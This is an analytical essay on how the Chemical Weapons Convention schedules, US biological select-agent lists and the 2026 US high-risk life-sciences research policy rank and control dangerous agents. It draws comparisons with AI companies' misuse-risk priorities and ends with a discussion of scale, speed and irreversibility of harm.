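| Who makes declarations | Production facilities, before opening and every year | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
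| Routine inspections | Systematic, with monitoring instruments on site | Sites above ten times the declaration threshold, at most twice a year | Some of the larger producers |

Only Schedule 1 limits how much a country may have. Each member must normally concentrate its production in a single small facility. Outside that facility, one site doing protective work may make up to 10 kg a year, and so may medical and research sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to make declarations. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. The number of inspections has no fixed maximum, and their frequency depends on the risk from the chemicals, the facility and the work done there.

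Companies may make as much of a Schedule 2 chemical as they can sell to customers in member countries, provided they report it. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 96 hours. They check that production matches the declarations, that nobody has diverted the chemicals, and that the site is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals. When deciding how often to return, they consider the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts on site and how readily the plant could switch to making weapons. The system therefore ranks factories as well as chemicals, and inspectors can visit one plant more often than another that handles the same chemical.

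The Schedule 3 threshold is 30 tonnes, which is 30,000 times the lowest threshold in Schedule 2. It applies only to plants that produce a Schedule 3 chemical, so a company that buys one as an ingredient does not have to declare it.

Inspectors also visit some plants that make organic chemicals not listed in the schedules. According to NACWC, those plants file one declaration and update it when something changes, while sites with scheduled chemicals report every year on their past and planned activities.

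### Phosgene, saxitoxin and chlorine

Applying these rules to three poisons is a way to test whether they produce a sensible order. One is phosgene, to which histories of the First World War usually attribute most of the war's gas deaths. The exact share is hard to establish, but it would not affect the schedules, because the guidelines take into account whether a chemical has been a weapon, not how many people it killed.

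Phosgene is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it on a large scale to make foams, plastics and pharmaceuticals, although its toxicity and history as a weapon would fit Schedule 1. Schedule 1 would let each country hold no more than a tonne of it and would ban its use in ordinary manufacturing, which would effectively close those industries. Requiring the larger producers to report is about as much control as governments could impose without ending the trade.

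Saxitoxin, a poison that occurs in some algae and cyanobacteria, has almost no record of use as a weapon, yet it is in Schedule 1. Ricin is the only other toxin listed there by name. The Biological Weapons Convention, a separate treaty, also bans the use of toxins for weapons. The annex gives no reasons for listing individual chemicals, but the reasons for listing saxitoxin are easy to infer from the guidelines. It is lethal in very small amounts and has hardly any commercial use, so strict limits cost industry almost nothing.

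Saxitoxin has hardly any legitimate use, but medical laboratories need tiny quantities for tests. The treaty's members therefore relaxed one rule for transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. Instead of giving 30 days' notice, the governments involved can notify the OPCW by the time the transfer takes place. This eased the main burden on legitimate users while keeping saxitoxin in Schedule 1.

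Chlorine's absence from all three schedules is harder to explain. Armies used it in the First World War, and OPCW investigators have concluded that attackers used it in Syria's civil war. It seems to meet the guidelines for Schedule 3 nearly as well as phosgene does, since it has a history as a weapon and industry makes it in large commercial quantities. It is less toxic than phosgene, but the guidelines require only that a chemical's toxicity and other properties "might" enable its use as a weapon.

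Negotiators most likely left chlorine unlisted because monitoring it would cost a great deal and reveal little. Waterworks and chemical plants worldwide depend on it, and production totals from those plants would not help inspectors work out what anyone meant to do with the gas. This is an inference from the treaty's concern for peaceful industry. The guidelines don't settle the matter, because they would also have supported listing chlorine.

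The treaty scrutinizes saxitoxin most, phosgene second and chlorine least, whereas a ranking by recorded deaths would put phosgene first and saxitoxin last. Someone who thinks observed harm should count most could fairly object that saxitoxin gets the strictest checks despite having almost no victims, while chlorine, which attackers have used this century, gets no routine checks.

Strict checks on saxitoxin take little effort because few people have any reason to hold it. Removing them would free few resources for inspections elsewhere. The OPCW also has ways to control weapons other than routine inspection. For Syria, it created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place and an Investigation and Identification Team to find out who was responsible. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), by a former OPCW policy officer,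 points out that neither body appears in the treaty. The OPCW thus did put a great deal of effort into responding to recorded harm, but it did so by investigating attacks rather than counting chlorine at factories.

### A ranking that counts availability

Military planners have ranked many industrial chemicals for a different purpose. International Task Force 25, a study group formed in 1994, considered how poisonous each chemical is and how widely companies make, store and transport it. Its ranking, often described as NATO's, places both chlorine and phosgene in the high-hazard group.

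Widespread industrial use therefore raises a chemical's rank with the task force and lowers it in the treaty. Each approach suits the people who use it. A commander has to protect troops against whatever they are likely to encounter, including gas from a damaged factory, so common chemicals deserve more preparation than rare ones. An arms inspector looks for chemicals that have no innocent explanation, and common chemicals nearly always have one.

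It is unclear how much availability affected the 1994 ranking. The Joint Program Executive Office for Chemical and Biological Defense, a US military body, criticised that ranking and its 2003 successor as "primarily toxicity based". It also thought both gave too little attention to chemicals that burn or react violently. It proposed a replacement that would use data on worldwide production, distribution and industrial use, and would calculate probability with a simple formula. That is closer to expected harm than anything in the schedules, which don't include probability.

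When a chemical is widely available, an attack with it is easier and so more likely, but restricting it is also a greater burden on everyone else and less likely to stop the attacker. A hazard list used to plan protective equipment and emergency response can rank available chemicals higher without weighing the drawbacks of restriction, because those measures don't limit anyone's access to the chemical.

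### How the Novichok agents reached Schedule 1

For their first 22 years, the schedules did not change. The exception came after an assassination attempt in an English cathedral city.

Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations. Putting them on a public list could have exposed intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new class of weapon. The original Schedule 1 therefore omitted chemicals that fitted its guidelines very well. Any published ranking of dangers has this problem, because it may help the people it is meant to stop.

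There were public claims about the agents. Kelle recounts that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked at the subject in 2011, but there was not enough public information to confirm what the agents were, either then or in 2018.

In March 2018 someone used one of them in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. The attack also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. That summer the same chemical killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who had not been a target. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

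#### The bargain over the list

Within a month of the first attack, Guatemala's delegation raised the possibility of changing the schedules. In October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States formally proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. In response, Russia proposed a package of five groups in November, including small parts of those two families, one further Novichok agent and some carbamates, which are chemically unrelated nerve agents.

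The OPCW's staff assessed both proposals against the guidelines. They found no obstacle to the joint proposal but concluded that Russia's fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Executive Council, which runs the organisation between annual conferences, recommended the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February. Under the treaty, members then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the recommendation and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the full conference.

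Russia dropped its fifth group that September, and in November the members adopted the rest by consensus. The changes are dated 27 November 2019 and took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) lists three new families and one single chemical, and describes this as the first amendment of the Annex on Chemicals since the treaty took effect. OPCW (2020) explained to members that the existing Schedule 1 rules apply to facilities that handle the new entries.

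The process took 27 months from the Salisbury attack, even though changing the schedules is quicker than amending the treaty's main text, which would require a special conference and national ratifications. Members agreed to lengthen the list even while some were accusing each other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the decision showed the treaty's "adaptability" (Kimball, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*).

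#### What the incident contributed

The Salisbury attack clearly triggered the amendment, but the amount of harm cannot explain it, since one person died. Governments did not add chlorine to a schedule after the chlorine attacks in Syria, and they have kept phosgene in Schedule 3 despite its far larger death toll.

The attack mattered more as evidence than for its number of victims. Before 2018, the agents were known only from secret intelligence and unconfirmed publications. After the attack, independent laboratories analysed samples and established that somebody had such a weapon and was willing to use it. Newspapers everywhere were also printing the name, which weakened the main argument for secrecy. An incident can change a ranking by removing doubt that a threat is real, even if it has few victims.

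The carbamates were added without a poisoning to prompt the decision. The United States had studied them during the Cold War but never made them into weapons. Russia included them in its package, they met the guidelines, and accepting them helped produce a consensus. Politics influenced which dangerous chemicals were discussed, and the guidelines then provided a reason to accept some and reject others.

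Agreement was easier because the controls would disrupt little legitimate activity. The Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents. When the Australian regulator consulted industry, it found nobody in the country with any current or past interest in making, processing or using the new chemicals, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*.

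That allowed negotiators to write very broad entries. Kelle gives one estimate that the joint proposal covered about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, not counting some variations. Russia objected that some of them might not be especially toxic. It was probably right, but a rule that covers too many chemicals does little harm if no company wants to make them. An equally broad entry for common industrial compounds would have burdened thousands of legitimate businesses.

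### Do the schedules lag behind and leave gaps?

The Novichok case also supports the main objection to control by list. Soviet chemists began developing these agents in the 1970s, according to former scientists in the programme, but Schedule 1 did not include them until 2020. Listing an agent late may also leave evidence undeclared because, as Costanzi and Koblentz note, governments do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where the agents were reportedly developed.

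The new entries soon proved incomplete too. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW analyzed the case at Germany's request. It identified a Novichok-type nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched none of the entries. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that spring that the amendment left related chemicals uncovered, and had urged members to list whole families, which would narrow the gaps. Kelle argues that no list can ever be complete, and the Navalny case supports that view.

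Chlorine, by contrast, is missing because it is too common to monitor in this way, so faster updates would not close this gap.

Defenders of the treaty reply that neither kind of gap is a legal loophole. Under the general-purpose criterion, Novichok agents were already illegal as weapons when the attackers used one in Salisbury, and chlorine is illegal as a weapon without being on any list. So Britain could accuse Russia of breaking the treaty in March 2018 without waiting for an amendment. Mistakes in the list would be much more dangerous if it had to define the crime as well as direct the inspectors.

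AI companies' rules have a similar division, since misuse that is not on the priority list, such as persuasion at OpenAI, can still break a company's other policies. The comparison supports having a short list if the general ban behind it is real. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because the chemical treaty has outside inspectors and a company largely polices itself.

The general-purpose criterion does not itself give inspectors a way to detect violations. Chemicals outside the schedules are routinely declared only if they come from the organic chemical plants that must report, and that rule does not cover chlorine because it contains no carbon. Officials also could not drop the lists and rely on purpose alone, because customs officers and regulators need to know what to look for. Kelle observes that people without training in chemistry already struggle to tell whether a molecule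 belongs to a listed family.

When an unlisted chemical is used in an attack, the response depends on what governments are willing to do. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents that did not answer their questions and accused several European governments of misusing the treaty. The following month 55 members repeated the request. The treaty also allows any member to seek a challenge inspection on another's territory, but these members had not demanded one when Kelle wrote in 2022. Kelle doubted that an inspection could prove who was responsible and expected a request for one to divide the members further.

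## How biological agents are ranked for control

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, contains no schedules of specific organisms. It bans weapons by purpose, as the general-purpose criterion does for chemicals. Governments may keep microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that suit peaceful or protective work. The treaty also has no inspectors, so its members never had to decide which laboratories to visit first. In the 1990s they tried to negotiate an inspection system and drafted a list of agents to go with it, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

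National authorities needed lists of biological agents to make practical decisions, such as which vaccines a health department should stockpile or which freezers a university should lock. The ban on germ warfare does not settle these questions. The lists mostly agree about smallpox and anthrax but differ over less famous diseases, largely because each authority wrote its list for a different purpose.

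### The CDC's three categories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, took charge of planning for bioterrorism in 1999 and had to choose which diseases to plan for first. That June it brought together disease specialists, health officials, intelligence experts and police for two days. As Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002) recount in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*, the group went through existing lists of possible weapons, and members with security clearance also saw classified intelligence. They picked the agents that seemed most threatening to civilians. CDC staff then scored these on four criteria:

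- Public health impact, meaning how much illness and death the disease causes.
- The potential to reach a large population, including by spreading from person to person.
- Public perception, meaning fear and possible civil disruption.
- The need for special preparation by the health system.

The CDC published its scales in an appendix, *Risk-Matrix Analysis Process Used to Evaluate Potential Biological Threat Agents* (2002). For deaths, an agent got three points if it kills at least half of untreated patients, two if it kills 21 to 49%, and one if it kills 20% or fewer. For preparation, it got a point for each of three measures it required: stockpiling medicines, improving surveillance and education, and speeding up laboratory diagnosis.

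Fear is harder to measure, so staff estimated it by counting news headlines about each disease. They searched headlines from about 233 newspapers and 70 radio and television sources for the year ending in June 1999. A disease that appeared in more than 45 headlines got three points, and one that appeared in fewer than five got none.

Category A agents could cause mass casualties, and most need broad preparations. Category B agents generally cause less illness and death and need fewer special measures. Category C agents do not seem to be a high risk now but could become one. The table gives some of the scores.

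| Disease | Deaths if untreated | Public fear | Special preparation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 2 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Anthrax | 3 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Botulism | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola | 3 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Tularaemia | 2 | 1 | 3 | A |
| Glanders | 3 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Q fever | 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Cholera | 1 | 3 | 1 | B |

Botulism and glanders have the same scores for deaths and for every criterion the table leaves out. Botulism is in the higher category only because it had received more news coverage and needed one more kind of preparation. Fear alone was not enough to put a disease in the higher category, since cholera scored as high as anthrax on news coverage and still ended up in Category B.

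Rotz and colleagues say that the final categories came from an overall evaluation of the scores, but they give no formula. Adding the points with equal weights happens to reproduce the split, since every scored disease in Category A gets at least 10 points and none in Category B gets more than 9. Without the headline count, glanders ties with tularaemia and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, so the count probably mattered at the boundary between the categories.

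There is a case for counting public fear, because frightened people can overwhelm hospitals even if few are infected, and a health department has to plan for that. But headlines from a single year are a poor measure of how people would behave in an attack. They also partly reflect how much officials and journalists already talk about a disease, which makes the ranking a little circular.

#### Severity without probability

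The CDC group had no information about whether an attacker was more likely to use one agent than another, so it left likelihood out of its ranking. The categories therefore rank agents by how severe an attack would be if it happened, rather than by expected harm. Rotz and colleagues acknowledge that small attacks may be more likely than large ones, and that terrorists were still most likely to use guns or explosives, but argue that health agencies have to prepare for a catastrophe that remains possible. The US government later tried to estimate the probabilities of attack in its bioterrorism risk assessment.

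The categories also reflect how much preparation an agent still requires, so its score should fall once the health system is ready for it. The CDC staff gave the example of smallpox, which would score lower on the need for special preparation if there were enough vaccine and better diagnosis. Smallpox would probably stay in Category A anyway, because even with no points for preparation it would have 10 in the equal-weight sum, the same as tularaemia.

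The availability of treatment can raise or lower a disease's ranking, depending on the scheme. The CDC's scheme adds a point if there is a medicine worth stockpiling. A European Union formula multiplies scores for factors such as mortality and spread between people, then subtracts points for available drugs and vaccines, according to *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*. The European Medicines Agency, which advises on what to prescribe, puts major infections that have a treatment in its first group and agents with no specific treatment to recommend in its third. *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019* shows plague in the first group and Nipah virus in the third. This grouping is reasonable for prescribing advice, but as a ranking of danger it would wrongly place agents with no specific treatment below treatable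 ones.

### Select agents

The CDC's categories guide preparation, but restrictions come from the rules on *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that US law regulates because of their potential threat. Congress ordered controls on transfers in 1996 and extended them to possession and use in 2002.

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to list every agent and toxin with the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The secretary must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, how people catch it, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary may also add other criteria, including the needs of children. The list must be reviewed at least every two years.

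As with the chemical schedules, officials must consider these criteria, but an agent does not have to meet them all to be listed. The law also does not require evidence that anyone has used the agent as a weapon. Laboratories that hold a listed agent must register, accept inspections and give the government the names of staff with access, so that the Attorney General can check them against criminal, immigration and security databases.

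CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) gives reasons for individual decisions, unlike the chemical annex. The review removed or excluded 13 agents and toxins and added three viruses. It removed herpes B, a monkey virus, because people rarely catch it, it seldom spreads between them, and several licensed drugs treat it. One bacterial toxin was removed partly because there were no known human cases of the disease it causes.

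The CDC kept Q fever on the list, although commenters pointed out that it is usually mild, that antibiotics work against it and that the bacterium is common in American milk. The CDC agreed that few patients die, but replied that chronic cases can need years of treatment and that the disease could incapacitate large numbers of people. It also cited past weapons programmes that had developed the bacterium for that purpose. Neither mortality nor the lack of a treatment would justify the listing, so it depended largely on the open-ended criterion.

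The CDC added Chapare and Lujo, two newly discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses, to the list although there was little research on them. Critics said there was no valid evidence that terrorists could use them effectively. The CDC based its decision on the high death rates in the few known outbreaks and on the viruses' resemblance to relatives already on the list. The similarity criterion in Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty relies on the same kind of prediction.

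Saxitoxin, which is in Schedule 1, is also a select agent. The CDC kept it on the list because it is acutely toxic and chemically stable and has no antidote.

#### Tier 1

By 2008 the list had grown to 79 agents, all subject to the same basic rules, according to *Trimming tiers*. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) directed officials to consider shortening the list and to create a top group, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. The revised list had 66 agents.

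In 2012, the CDC put 11 entries in Tier 1, covering smallpox, anthrax, plague, tularaemia, botulism, Ebola, Marburg, glanders and melioidosis. The total is sometimes given as 13 because the Agriculture Department added the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest. Neither virus threatens human health, but both qualify because the executive order behind Tier 1 includes economic damage among its criteria.

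Glanders and melioidosis are in Tier 1, although the CDC's public health planners had put both in Category B. Lassa fever was an example for Category A but is not in Tier 1. These differences are probably because Tier 1 gives weight to military history. Azizisearch's *Select Agent Program*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, attributes four criteria to the 2012 rule, one of which is a history of weaponisation or current interest in it. German agents infected Allied horses with glanders in the First World War. Glanders made almost no headlines in 1999, which lowered its score with the CDC's planners, but a lack of press coverage gives a laboratory no reason to guard it less carefully.

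### The Australia Group's export list

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among more than 40 governments to coordinate their export controls. Its members require a licence to export the pathogens and toxins on a common list. The group is not based on a treaty, so each government enforces the list through its own law. The shared list makes it harder for a buyer whom one member turns down to order from another.

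The 1999 CDC meeting consulted an earlier version of the export control list, which had a core list and a warning list. Today's list has no tiers comparable to the American ones. This suits export control, because an exporter either needs a licence or does not, and the licensing officer can judge the risk from the buyer and the stated use. A low-ranking agent can therefore appear beside a notorious one. For example, the list includes the bacterium that causes typhoid, which is not a select agent in the United States.

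### Smallpox, salmonella and anthrax

Smallpox is at the top of both American rankings, although nobody has caught it naturally since 1977. Rotz and colleagues explain its rank by comparing it with brucellosis, a Category B disease. Smallpox kills about 30% of untreated patients, while brucellosis kills 2% or fewer. Smallpox also spreads from person to person, and preparing for it required more vaccine, surveillance and training.

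The absence of smallpox cases makes the public more vulnerable, because countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication and most people alive today have no immunity. Rotz and colleagues expect that eradicating other diseases may put them on the list for the same reason. The CDC made a similar argument when it listed the SARS virus, which had killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 and then stopped circulating. Observed harm still matters to the ranking, because doctors know how deadly smallpox is from the many people it killed over a long period. But the recent lack of cases is a poor guide to what an attack would do.

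The bioterrorist attack that made the most people ill in the United States used salmonella. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars in the town of The Dalles, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election, and about 750 people fell ill. The CDC nevertheless puts salmonella in Category B, among the threats to food safety, and it is not a select agent.

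Mortality is the deciding factor in this case, and all the victims in Oregon survived. Salmonella makes more than a million Americans ill every year, so doctors and health departments are used to dealing with it and need little special preparation. Controls on possession would also heavily burden hospitals and food-testing laboratories, which handle the bacterium constantly, for a small gain. Chlorine is missing from the chemical schedules for much the same reason.

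Category B agents still receive attention, mainly through better surveillance and greater awareness among doctors. These are sensible responses to deliberate food poisoning, and Rotz and colleagues cite the Oregon attack as a reason to protect food supplies. People who would put observed harm first can object that this ranks an attack that happened below one that never has, but guarding salmonella as closely as smallpox would not have protected the diners any better.

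In 1999, the CDC's experts gave anthrax top marks for deaths, public fear and the need for special preparation. Its rank therefore did not result from the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The letters did lead Congress to change the rules, in a law passed in May 2002.

The investigation into the 2001 anthrax letters then changed the controls again. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A lock on the laboratory door does not stop someone with legitimate access. The White House *Fact Sheet* on the 2010 order links the new security measures to the investigators' findings about the perpetrator and to the growth since 2001 in the number of laboratories working with these agents. Under the rules that followed, institutions must assess people before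 giving them access to a Tier 1 agent and keep monitoring them afterwards.

Like the Salisbury poisoning, the attack mattered mainly as evidence. It showed that the danger could come from inside the defensive programme, and that an attack that killed five people could disrupt the post and close congressional offices. The order refers to public confidence, so the ranking can account for that kind of disruption without measuring press coverage.

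### From listing organisms to listing experiments

Controls based on a list of organisms apply equally to routine and alarming work on the same virus. They also don't cover a harmless microbe that someone has made dangerous. In 2004 a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink focused on types of experiment instead. Its report described seven that deserve review before they begin, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen infect new hosts.

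The US government at first combined the two approaches. Its 2012 and 2014 policies on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning legitimate research that others could misuse, covered certain kinds of experiment, but only with certain organisms. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* gives the number as 15 pathogens, including Ebola and avian influenza. The policies did not cover an experiment with an unlisted virus, however risky it was. Separate guidance in 2017 dealt with pathogens that could start a pandemic.

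A May 2024 policy merged these two strands. Work on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny under the policy (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the new version an A minus.

The policy never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than a year. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration published it on 28 July.

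#### The policy of July 2026

The new document, U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It applies to any biological agent, and what matters is the outcome of the research. There are seven outcomes of concern:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
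- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Most of these appeared in the Fink report, according to virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). GOF stands for "gain of function", research that gives an organism new or stronger properties.

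Research with an outcome on the list is banned only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or serious losses to agriculture. The government will not fund such research if it seeks or achieves a listed outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so. If the research could lead to a listed outcome but the risk is not substantial, an independent review body must examine the proposal before an agency can fund it.

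Research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. This definition excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentage, so two panels could set different thresholds, but it still gives more guidance on probability than the CDC's categories or the chemical schedules do.

The ban covers more than agents known to have caused harm. A footnote includes mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which nobody has yet made. Wain-Hobson welcomes their inclusion as in line with the concerns of many scientists who had warned about them in the journal *Science*.

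The policy also covers artificial intelligence, but lightly. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that uses models to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers "of concern". The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent itself. The White House science office will set up a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

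The shift away from lists is partial because the select agent rules remain in force alongside the policy. Laboratories that work with listed organisms must still register and screen their staff, and the government uses the seven outcomes to decide which experiments to fund.

Much of the new system does not yet exist. Agencies have until 17 November 2026, 120 days from 20 July, to give research institutions guidance on carrying it out. Projects flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, sets its own requirements, according to its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

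### The burden on defensive research

The people who work with dangerous pathogens are mostly trying to protect others from them, and they have objected to nearly all of these controls. When the CDC proposed listing the SARS virus in 2009, all ten comments opposed the listing. Commenters argued that cost and paperwork would drive experts away from important work and make the public less safe. At the time of the final rule, up to 38 unregistered institutions may have held the virus or its genetic material. They had to register, destroy the material or transfer it to a registered holder.

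The CDC went ahead with the listing because the virus was highly dangerous and had no vaccine or proven treatment, which is also the best argument for doing more research on it. The agency gave existing holders an extra four months to comply. It acknowledged that it had little information on what the new security measures would cost individual sites. The objectors' warnings were predictions, and neither side could show how much research the listing would prevent.

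Regulators accept that these controls burden research. The White House warned in the 2010 order that costly and complicated rules could discourage legitimate research, and officials created Tier 1 partly so they could reserve the strictest security for a few agents. The U.S. Code requires the government to keep listed agents available for research and education, and exempts diagnostic laboratories under certain conditions. The CDC has also narrowed entries that were too broad. It used to regulate all conotoxins, a large family of compounds from sea snail venom, although most are harmless to people and one is an approved painkiller. It now regulates only a small, highly toxic group of them.

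Replacing named organisms with outcomes may make this problem worse. A scientist can quickly check whether a virus is on a list, but deciding whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of making a microbe more harmful takes judgement. A researcher who fails to recognise and report that their work carries this risk can lose federal funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2026), says the line between banned and reviewable research is ambiguous and expects the policy to hinder preparation for outbreaks. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, was less happy with this policy than with the last one. He thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

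The U.S. Government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and that reviewers should weigh such benefits against the risks. Reviewers can also finish within 30 days in an emergency or where national security requires it. These assurances depend on guidance that agencies have yet to write. At least until they do, the ASM has a strong point about clarity, because a cautious university will tell its staff to avoid any work that the policy might cover.

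### Agents that no list names

Organisms that people have altered or invented are also hard to list. In 1999 the CDC's experts discussed engineered agents but left them out. Rotz and colleagues explain that nobody could predict what such agents would be like, so health officials could not plan specific measures against them. That is a fair reason to omit them from a list used to decide which vaccines to buy, but if a control list omits them too, the controls could miss them.

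*Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (National Academies, 2010) recounts that a federal advisory board later raised this problem. Natural variation and genetic modification make it unclear which organisms any list of named species covers, and synthetic biology might produce new pathogens unrelated to existing ones. The Navalny poisoning showed the same weakness in the chemical schedules.

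A policy based on outcomes is better than a list at helping regulators spot a new pathogen in advance. Defenders of lists can point out that the treaty bans a biological weapon whether or not its organism has a name, and that the select agent rules also cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but neither provision helps regulators spot new pathogens. Wain-Hobson praises case-by-case review of borderline research because no number of lists could anticipate everything that biologists might do.

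However, the 2026 policy also has a gap. It relies on grants and honest declarations, and someone who meant to make a weapon would not apply for a grant. Institutions that take federal money must look for and report dangerous work funded by others, but those that take none are only encouraged to follow the rules. The U.S. Government says that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

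## Scale, speed and irreversibility of harm

Suppose one kind of misuse kills 1,000 people every year in separate incidents, while another has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once. Both have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, so a government that looked only at expected harm would give them equal priority. The criteria that the EU and the AI companies use would give priority to the second.

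Over a century, the separate incidents kill about 100,000 people. The massacre category has a 37% chance of killing nobody, a 37% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 26% chance of killing at least twice that many. Some people would prefer the massacre category because it offers a fair chance that everyone survives. Ranking it higher for control therefore requires a further argument. The usual arguments depend on how many people a single event harms, how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it.

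### Telling the properties apart

Scale is the size of a single event. An attack on a power grid has greater scale than any one of a million scams by unconnected criminals, even though the scams may do more damage in total. Speed is how much of the harm happens before anyone can respond, so it depends on the responders as well as the attacker. Harm is irreversible, or irremediable, if no feasible measure can stop or repair it once it has begun.

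These properties often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. The examples in the table separate them.

| Example | Large single event | Too fast for a response | Irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers black out a region for two days | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| A crop disease spreads over several years and nobody can eradicate it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classmates copy and share a fake nude picture of a pupil | No | Often | Largely |
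| A romance scammer works on a victim for weeks | No | No | Partly, if the bank recovers some money |
| An engineered virus starts a pandemic | Yes | Largely | Yes |

One of OpenAI's criteria can be met by either speed or irreversibility, so the blackout could meet it because it happens fast, and the crop disease because it can't be undone. The picture of the pupil could meet it too, because nobody can recall every copy. If such pictures rank low, it must be because of their scale or how a company defines severe harm.

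Both categories in the opening example cause deaths, so their harm is equally irreversible for the victims. They differ in whether society has a chance to correct its mistakes between one death and the next.

### Events that overwhelm the response

The argument from scale is that once an event exceeds the capacity of hospitals, insurers or governments, the damage grows faster than the number of people first affected. Some people who would have been safe in a smaller event then die or lose money.

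For example, suppose that one kind of misuse makes 5,000 people critically ill over a year, and hospitals save 80% of them, so 1,000 die. Another kind has a 1% yearly chance of making 500,000 people critically ill in the same week, so the expected number of patients is also 5,000 a year. If hospitals could treat everyone, 100,000 would die, as in the opening example. But if hospitals have room for only 20,000 patients, of whom they save 16,000, and everyone else dies, the death toll is 484,000. The expected toll is then 4,840 deaths a year, nearly five times that of the first kind.

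Insurers face a similar problem. If the 1,000 yearly deaths are independent, the yearly total will rarely differ from the average by more than about 60, and an insurer can set its premiums accordingly. To cover the massacre, it would need enough money in any given year to pay 100,000 claims, a hundred times the average. An insurer that runs out of money also cannot pay unrelated claims. A state can fail in much the same way if it loses too many officials, police officers and taxpayers at once.

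These are good reasons to think that a count of initial victims understates the harm of a very large event, but they don't justify adding extra weight to a complete estimate of expected harm. If the figure of 100,000 deaths includes patients whom full hospitals turned away, extra weight for scale counts those patients twice. Large disasters also prompt foreign aid and the use of emergency powers, which a thousand scattered deaths do not, so some damage may grow more slowly than the number of victims. The argument is strongest for losses that a death count leaves out, such as a government's ability to protect the people who survive.

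### Why past averages tend to be too low

In the opening example, everyone knows the true probabilities. In practice, people estimate them partly from past events. These estimates are wrong in a predictable direction when losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total.

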